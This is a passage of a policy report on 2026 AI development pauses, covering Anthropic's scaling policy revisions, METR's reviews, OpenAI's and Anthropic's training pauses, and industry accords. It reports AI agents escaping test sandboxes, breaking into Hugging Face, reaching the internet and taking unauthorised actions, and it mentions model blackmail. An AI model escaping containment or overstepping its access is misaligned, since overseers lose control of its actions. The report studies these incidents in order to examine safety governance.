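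The two differ most on automated AI research. Anthropic set a single threshold for it, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic recommends that a developer past this threshold make a strong argument that nobody, even with the backing of a leading state, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that training has given the models dangerous goals.

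Anthropic's own plan is to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, assess its models' alignment systematically, and attack its own safeguards more effectively than outside bug hunters do. It will also publish the results for external review. A company could finish all of these projects and still be unable to make the recommended argument. In that case, the new policy requires it to report the gap, whereas the old one would have required it to stop.

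The projects appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic calls public targets and "not hard commitments". Missing a goal does not stop a training run, but setting one can still lead to finished work. In February Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that matched its whole bug bounty programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, almost three months early.

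Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer make the decision. They may argue that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. If that argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help govern the company. If Anthropic also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must publish how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

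### Commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the policy lists the circumstances in which Anthropic still promises to delay. These promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold. The table follows the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which kept the commitments of version 3.0.

| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What it has promised | When a delay may end |
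|---|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that none will soon develop a highly capable model | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | When it has that argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all those with such a model, or soon to have one, can make strong safety arguments | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction | When it has caught up with them |
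| It has strong evidence that one of them uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | No delay is necessarily required |

Anthropic makes no promise to delay when a close competitor's safety is weak or unknown, although people who worry about a race have this situation in mind. One careless competitor is enough to create it, because the promise to match competitors' safety requires strong evidence about all of them. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which circumstances apply.

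If every leading company adopted the same appendix and several of them crossed the threshold together without strong safety arguments, none would have to delay. A company that pulled clearly ahead would have to stop, but only until the others drew close. The appendix could help a group of careful companies stay that way, but it doesn't require any company to be the first to become careful.

It also limits how much time a leader must spend on safety. In the opening example, where half of each alignment cycle is sped up, doubling research speed calls for a six-month delay. But a company two months ahead of its nearest competitor would have to delay by at most two months.

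### Later versions and a higher threshold

Version 3.1, in April, added a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic said it had always been free to do so. It does sometimes accept delays. On 30 November it announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). But competitors deciding whether to slow down cannot count on Anthropic to pause just because it is free to.

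The same version clarified the research threshold. A company reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of progress in overall capabilities, which requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity.

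In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Under Cotra's model, that takes about nine times as much research labour. AI would therefore be supplying most of the research effort before the threshold was reached, so the warning would come rather late.

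Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, made the acceleration test harder to meet.

Until then, progress had to reach double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It now also has to reach double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. If the expected rate were 1 unit a year and the fastest sustained rate 1.4, the threshold would rise from 2 units to 2.8. The trend must also now seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas previously it was enough that it "could".

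The change is defensible because a lucky run of good models should not count as automated research. But the threshold also defines a "highly capable" model, so changing it also postpones the promises to delay and the requirement for external review. The new wording took effect one week before 15 July, the cut-off date for the models in Anthropic's next Risk Report. Anthropic disclosed the change in that report, and nothing shows that it made the change to avoid an unwelcome finding. Still, outsiders have to trust Anthropic a lot if it can change its own threshold a week before measuring itself against it.

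### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of a broken promise

In a post published with version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its original hopes for the RSP. The policy did push Anthropic's staff to build better safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union began requiring companies to publish such plans.

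Anthropic had also expected the thresholds to build agreement about danger. When a model reached one, the company would introduce safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly failed. Models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them, which left Anthropic too uncertain to make a convincing case. Governments also moved slowly, and American politics shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

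Some safeguards required at the later safety levels also looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites research by RAND, a policy research organisation, on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND considers its highest standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible", and expects that meeting it will require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have made its own fourth and fifth levels easy to satisfy, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

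Anthropic's broadest argument is about collective action. It reasons that if a careful developer pauses while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. The argument is strongest for a long pause, because a company that pauses for less time than its lead is still ahead when it resumes. Anthropic also conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it gave up the general pledge in advance.

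In October 2026, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed Anthropic decisions that seemed to contradict the company's stated concerns. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Calvin charged the new RSP with abandoning "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when a company cannot provide enough assurance about risk. His list also included an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this will find it hard to stop for longer than its lead over competitors.

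Amodei replied at length, defending the changes to the RSP as necessary flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for California's AI safety law, strict filters against biological misuse and a delay to its Mythos model. More broadly, he argued that Anthropic wants to start a "race to the top", in which its example raises standards across the industry, and that a company at the frontier can do this far more effectively.

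Both have a point. Anthropic always called the RSP a living document and changed it openly, so it did not break its own rules. But it withdrew the substance of the pledge before reaching the levels where keeping it would have hurt Anthropic most. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but the purpose of a pledge is to give up the flexibility to choose when to do so.

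Other companies had already reserved similar freedom. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. OpenAI's wording is more restrictive than Anthropic's because OpenAI must meet conditions before it can relax a safeguard, while Anthropic now has to delay only if certain conditions are met.

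### Knowing when to pause

A pause that starts when the risk becomes too high works only if someone can measure the risk. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it published version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower research threshold. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that this judgment was more subjective than it would like.

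Biology is an example of why waiting for better evidence may not help. Models now pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In this report's opening model, these studies are work that AI does not speed up, and they delay both the decision to pause and the repair.

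The 2026 revision changed the burden of proof, which matters at least as much as the loss of the word "pause". Version 2.0 required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, so doubt counted in favour of caution, and Anthropic says it added safeguards in doubtful cases. Now Anthropic is committed to a delay only if it first determines that a model has crossed the research threshold and then has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, so doubt counts in favour of continuing.

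Outside reviewers have begun to test Anthropic's judgments. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to amend the public version and had prepared an updated review to match. Outside review can evidently improve a company's reasoning, although here it came after the company had made its decision.

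The next report, in August, raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog. The post also notes that models now score too near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, that it had not noticed for eleven months. Both problems make it harder to decide whether to pause, because a developer needs to know what its models can do and whether its safeguards work.

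In October, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the case on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

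The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A deeper investigation might have found either more or less evidence of safety.

Their findings are a serious problem for any pause that depends on measuring risk. If the methods might miss a higher risk, a developer cannot conclude from a low reading that it is safe to continue. And if the risk is low mainly because the models are not yet capable enough, a low reading becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. A developer could pass each review until shortly before it fails one, even though its alignment methods were never the reason it passed.

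Anthropic's argument also depends on the continuity view. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If either is true, the trigger would be least reliable when developers most needed it.

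The research threshold shows how hard it is to turn such evidence into a decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It was published on 5 November, 113 days after the cut-off date, which is about as long as METR's time horizons take to double.

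The threshold is a doubling of progress. METR's separate estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is also roughly twofold, with a range that extends well to either side. Mowshowitz explains that METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already contributing significantly during that period, a baseline without AI would be slower and the true acceleration larger. If the fastest three generations beat the average for the period, the ratio that version 3.4 requires would be smaller. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Even people who saw all the evidence could honestly disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed. Under the policy, Anthropic makes that decision, and it is also the company that would have to slow down.

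In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that these difficulties extend across the industry. Companies have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. They publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. Cotra worries that people are planning to audit companies' safety claims before those claims are specific enough to audit.

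One response is to require less certainty. Anthropic's version 3.4 allows for earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger milder safeguards, so a false alarm would be less disruptive. Another is to limit something an inspector can count, such as days of waiting or computing power. Those limits are less closely tied to the danger and will sometimes delay a harmless model. But after the RSP experience, a crude limit that outsiders can check looks more dependable than a precise one that rests on the developer's judgment. Anthropic may be moving in this direction. It plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

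### What the original pledge needed from others

Anthropic slightly overstates how firm its earlier policy was when it now says it would have followed it "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. Under the first version, Anthropic could have loosened its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 had a broader exception. Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

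Anthropic could start a pause alone, but it might have needed others' help to end one, because it could resume only after building the required safeguards. Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for a single company to build, and hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help. Without that help, a pause at the higher levels might never have ended, and the company would have had to leave the frontier or rewrite its policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, before it reached those levels.

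So the original pledge relied on rivals and governments, which was easy to miss because the headline promise was about Anthropic's own conduct. Anthropic states this reliance openly in the 2026 versions. It thinks the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are good enough, with countries harmonising their rules. After trying for two and a half years to lead by example, Anthropic was recommending what amounts to binding coordination.

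Shared rules would also make safeguards easier to build. Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers would need to secure their model weights against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, but members of the regime would not have to treat one another as threats. A company acting alone has to defend against everyone, so it needs more time to become safe than it would as a member.

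Anthropic is not similarly open about the case missing from Appendix A, in which a model is dangerous and a careless competitor is close behind. For that case, it has promised only to publish its reasoning and consider pausing. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. In 2023 Anthropic tried to impose that requirement on itself, but under the current policy, whether it holds back a model in a close race depends only on its willingness to do so.

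## Pauses that took place in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work for safety reasons in 2026, although no law or agreement required it. One pause lasted 11 days. The latest began in November and will last at least six weeks.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

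On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the resulting slowdown as perhaps the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model specifically over cyber risk.

OpenAI reported on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, staff strengthened the sandboxes (isolated environments) in which models run code, cut riskier jobs off from the internet and attacked their own defences to find weaknesses. They also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which sufficiently capable models use tools. Detectors now inspect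 a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and refer suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms is false, they are expected to stop the job.

Some work stayed on hold for more than two weeks. Many Astra jobs had to wait until OpenAI could move them to the new environments, and it moved safety and alignment work first. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, without setting a start date, until smaller runs had provided more evidence that the model was aligned. This delay was the part of the pause closest to what iterative alignment needs, because ending it depended on the model's behavior as well as the security around it.

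### The second stop, in September

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the public internet through a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it offline. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's two conditions for restarting, which were confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its own system).

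Work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI had announced the wider pause only on 25 September, so most of its frontier work may have stopped for little more than six days.

During the incident, the agent got past the improved internet isolation, one of the main repairs OpenAI had made in the summer. The monitoring worked much better, raising an alarm within 15 minutes and alerting human reviewers three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers of its defences. It also abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment training, even though the old run had already penalised this kind of escape.

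In about two months, OpenAI found a failure, repaired it, discovered that part of the repair was inadequate and tried again. Iteration worked here as its supporters hope, on a failure that was visible and did limited damage. But OpenAI mostly used the 11 days to repair the barriers around the model. Changing what a model tries to do can take much longer. Anthropic, for example, spent six months looking for a general fix for blackmail.

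On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter condition for future training, that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI developers cannot easily match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI restarted three days later.

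By November OpenAI had turned much of the emergency work into standing rules. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training has no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These rules make the next pause easier to start. In September OpenAI said that it would probably have to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

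### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after Claude models took unauthorised actions on real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The company built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. By the start of September it had resumed most of the work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

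On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later Anthropic revealed its own pause, which must already have begun by 19 August if it lasted several weeks. OpenAI was also slow to disclose its restart. It resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) shows. A rival that wanted to match these pauses would not have known at the time that Anthropic's had begun or that OpenAI's had ended.

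### A delay with no incident behind it

The summer and September pauses all followed something going wrong. Nolan quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who welcomed the summer pauses but wanted the next one to happen before any loss of control.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security than it had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic mainly wants time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident or credible concern about one prompted the decision. Anthropic is willing to extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO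 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Delaying pretraining matters because flaws that arise there are the hardest to repair, and work done before it starts can still influence everything that follows. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which may matter as much as the delay. As of early December, Anthropic was partway through the delay, and nobody outside the company could tell how much the extra weeks had improved.

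Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. As Lotz describes it, the rule covers only capability research, so alignment researchers could start using the new model at once. For those two weeks, AI would speed up their work more than it sped up capability research, which is the advantage a developer needs to keep its alignment cycles. The wait is short, though, and capability researchers can keep using the previous model during it. Amodei calls the rule a small first step towards a speed limit.

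### Stopping training, deployment or research

None of these pauses stopped a whole company. Fortune (2026) reported that in August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on its products. In September, ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for outside developers ran as normal.

Holding back one large training run suits iterative alignment well because it delays a developer's next model while letting researchers continue to study existing models and retrain smaller ones. OpenAI's September pause was less selective. It stopped evaluations and tool use along with training, so the company could not test how its best models behaved as agents. Stopping all three made sense while the containment had a known gap, but those terms would not suit a long pause.

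Anthropic also suspended deployment of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for some weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. A suspension like that gives alignment researchers extra time only if the developer also slows work on the next model.

The same problem arises if a company decides a model is too dangerous to sell. In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and have had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could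 slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

Anthropic also pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. For automated AI research, internal use matters most. If a company withheld its best model from the public while its own researchers used it to build the next one, the company would lose revenue and outside scrutiny, but its capabilities could still advance at full speed. Release dates are therefore poor evidence of whether a developer has slowed down.

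### Whether the companies lost ground

Neither company that paused fell visibly behind, judging by public releases. The rankings below come from *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

| Developer | Pauses from July to October | Later releases | Rank of its model on 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Some training, for several weeks | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November | First (Fable 5.2) |
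| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks; training and evaluation of its top models, for up to 11 days | GPT-6 Astra by 11 September; GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November | Second (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | None announced by early September | Four models in the seven weeks to 18 November | Third (Gemini 4 Neon) |

Google took first place on 28 October with Gemini 4 Carbon, which was then open only to selected users, and lost it within three weeks. This looks like the usual back-and-forth between leading developers, and any of it is hard to attribute to an 11-day pause.

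However, releases are a late and imprecise measure of the pauses' effects. The models released in autumn reflect work from both before and after the pauses, and any setback from Anthropic's pretraining delay will appear only in 2027. Nobody knows where OpenAI would have ranked if it had not paused. The safest conclusion is that pauses of this length caused no loss large enough for outsiders to notice.

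Several things probably limited the harm to the companies that paused. Products stayed on sale, and OpenAI had more demand than it could serve. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much of its computing power. A company that lacks computing power for its customers can presumably make money from some of the chips freed by a training pause. Anthropic and OpenAI also both paused in the summer, so neither gained a clear advantage over the other, though there is no sign that they planned this.

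Investors also stayed with Anthropic. The company disclosed its summer pause at the start of September and still completed the largest initial public offering on record in November, raising $81 billion. It announced the pretraining delay 11 days after its shares began trading (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In a short story, *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]*, a pause wipes out 50–70% of the company's value and puts its stock market listing on hold indefinitely. The two cases are not fully comparable, because the fictional pause costs Anthropic revenue and business, while the real ones did not affect its products.

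The safeguards still take up computing power and time after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and it says that its stricter security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A competitor that skipped those safeguards would have more computing power for experiments every day, which could eventually matter more than the two weeks lost to a pause.

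### Why weeks do not become months so easily

A company that stops for two weeks risks little if its rivals need months to catch up. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest competitor by three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead.

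METR's trend, in which time horizons double about every 3.6 months, gives a rough idea of how the risk grows. A rival on this trend would increase its time horizon by about 7% during an 11-day pause and about 30% during a six-week pause, and would increase it eightfold during the 10.8-month delay in one of the opening examples. The paused company would also improve somewhat by continuing its research, so the gap would grow a little less than this, but it could easily become large enough for customers to notice.

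Anthropic's six-week delay may also be too short for alignment. It is a little under a quarter of the six months needed in the opening example, where research doubles in speed and AI speeds up half of each alignment cycle. Six weeks would be enough by itself only if AI sped up about 88% of each cycle. Anthropic could instead delay each new generation by six weeks, but it would need more than four such delays within a year, and each would reduce its lead further unless rivals also slowed down.

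Commercial and political pressure would also build during a longer pause. Nolan describes companies trying to look responsible without slowing so much that customers leave for a more capable model. They can expect little protection from the White House. In September, according to Condon, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. Amodei also worries about authoritarian states building powerful AI first, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but none of the 2026 pauses tested that promise.

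It can be hard to tell how much a pause sets a company back, or how voluntary it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own short-term disadvantage, but adds that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways that are not obvious. OpenAI could hardly have continued running agents in an environment it knew they could escape from. The pretraining delay is better evidence of restraint, because Anthropic says there was no emergency. However, outsiders cannot check whether the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

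Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Less than three weeks later, the OpenAI agent got onto the internet.

January may be a harder test, because if Anthropic's safeguards are still not good enough by then, it will have to extend the delay, possibly while a rival releases a stronger model.

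## Voluntary coordination among American developers

An agreement among the leading American developers would make a long delay less risky for each of them. They moved towards one during 2026, at least in public, but they called for quite different things in the texts they wrote and signed.

### From an option to a plan

Anthropic acted first, publishing *When AI builds itself* on 4 June. Its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. Developers would need to verify that rivals around the world had slowed, so that nobody could secretly use the slowdown to get ahead. Clark and Favaro did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

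The day before Anthropic published its position, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules, and that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". The two positions differ but are compatible, because companies can build the means of slowing down while governments decide when to use them.

But OpenAI left most of the work to others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined the governance framework that OpenAI proposed around that time. The framework specified preemption, under which federal rules override state ones, in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that everything else would depend on. Eight days after OpenAI's document, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration.

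In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, a smaller developer. The signatories ask only that the US government support international work on the technical and political tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They warn that competition keeps each company and country from slowing alone. They do not ask for a slowdown, name a speed or promise anything on behalf of their employers.

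Some signatories wanted more. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped the companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped word the statement and that pacing was in everyone's interest, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

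Amodei went further on 12 September. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei still thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. He changed his mind because of the speed-up in AI research since the summer and the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

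His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require the other companies to do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps can overlap or come in a different order.

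Only the second step would slow anyone down, and Amodei's outline gives no figure for the limit. He also concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. So when he published the plan, Anthropic could carry out only one part of it alone, and that part would not slow development.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a span of nine hours. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with Amodei. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing, which is a real cost. But endorsing a general slowdown commits a company to very little until there is a written agreement on how much to slow down.

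### The White House accord

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

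The text fills about a page. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways |
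| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that staff fix the problems they find |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and make sure that problems are fixed |

None of the layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. A developer could double its rate of progress and still comply fully, as long as its controls worked and its board received the reports. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could in principle discuss the pace of development at those meetings. The companies made their commitments without waiting for laws, which may "eventually" follow.

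The accord carries no penalty either. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as deliberately light-touch, and neither Basu nor Mascellino reports any deadline for setting up the four layers. This light touch fits the administration's general approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

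The signatories already disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Since then, individual companies have taken most of the visible steps on their own. OpenAI turned its emergency measures into standing rules in November, and Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, though the accord required neither. Even the outside audit changed little for Anthropic, because METR had been reviewing its risk reports since early in the year. Companies with less outside scrutiny might have to change more. By November Amodei was proposing principles for legislation and listing what Anthropic had done voluntarily to follow them, which suggests that he did not expect the accord to be enough.

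The accord has so far gained no time for iterative alignment, but it may still be worth having as a safety measure. Several of the year's incidents involved monitoring that failed or problems that staff had noticed and not fixed, and the four layers address these failures.

### When a promise is enough

Whether companies could keep a promise to slow down depends on what each would gain by breaking it. In a hypothetical example, two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows the payoff to one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

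| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The developer slows | 4 | 0 |
| The developer races | 3 or 5 | 1 |

Both developers prefer slowing together (a payoff of 4 each) to racing each other (1 each). Each does worst if it slows while the other races. The payoff for racing against a rival that has slowed matters most.

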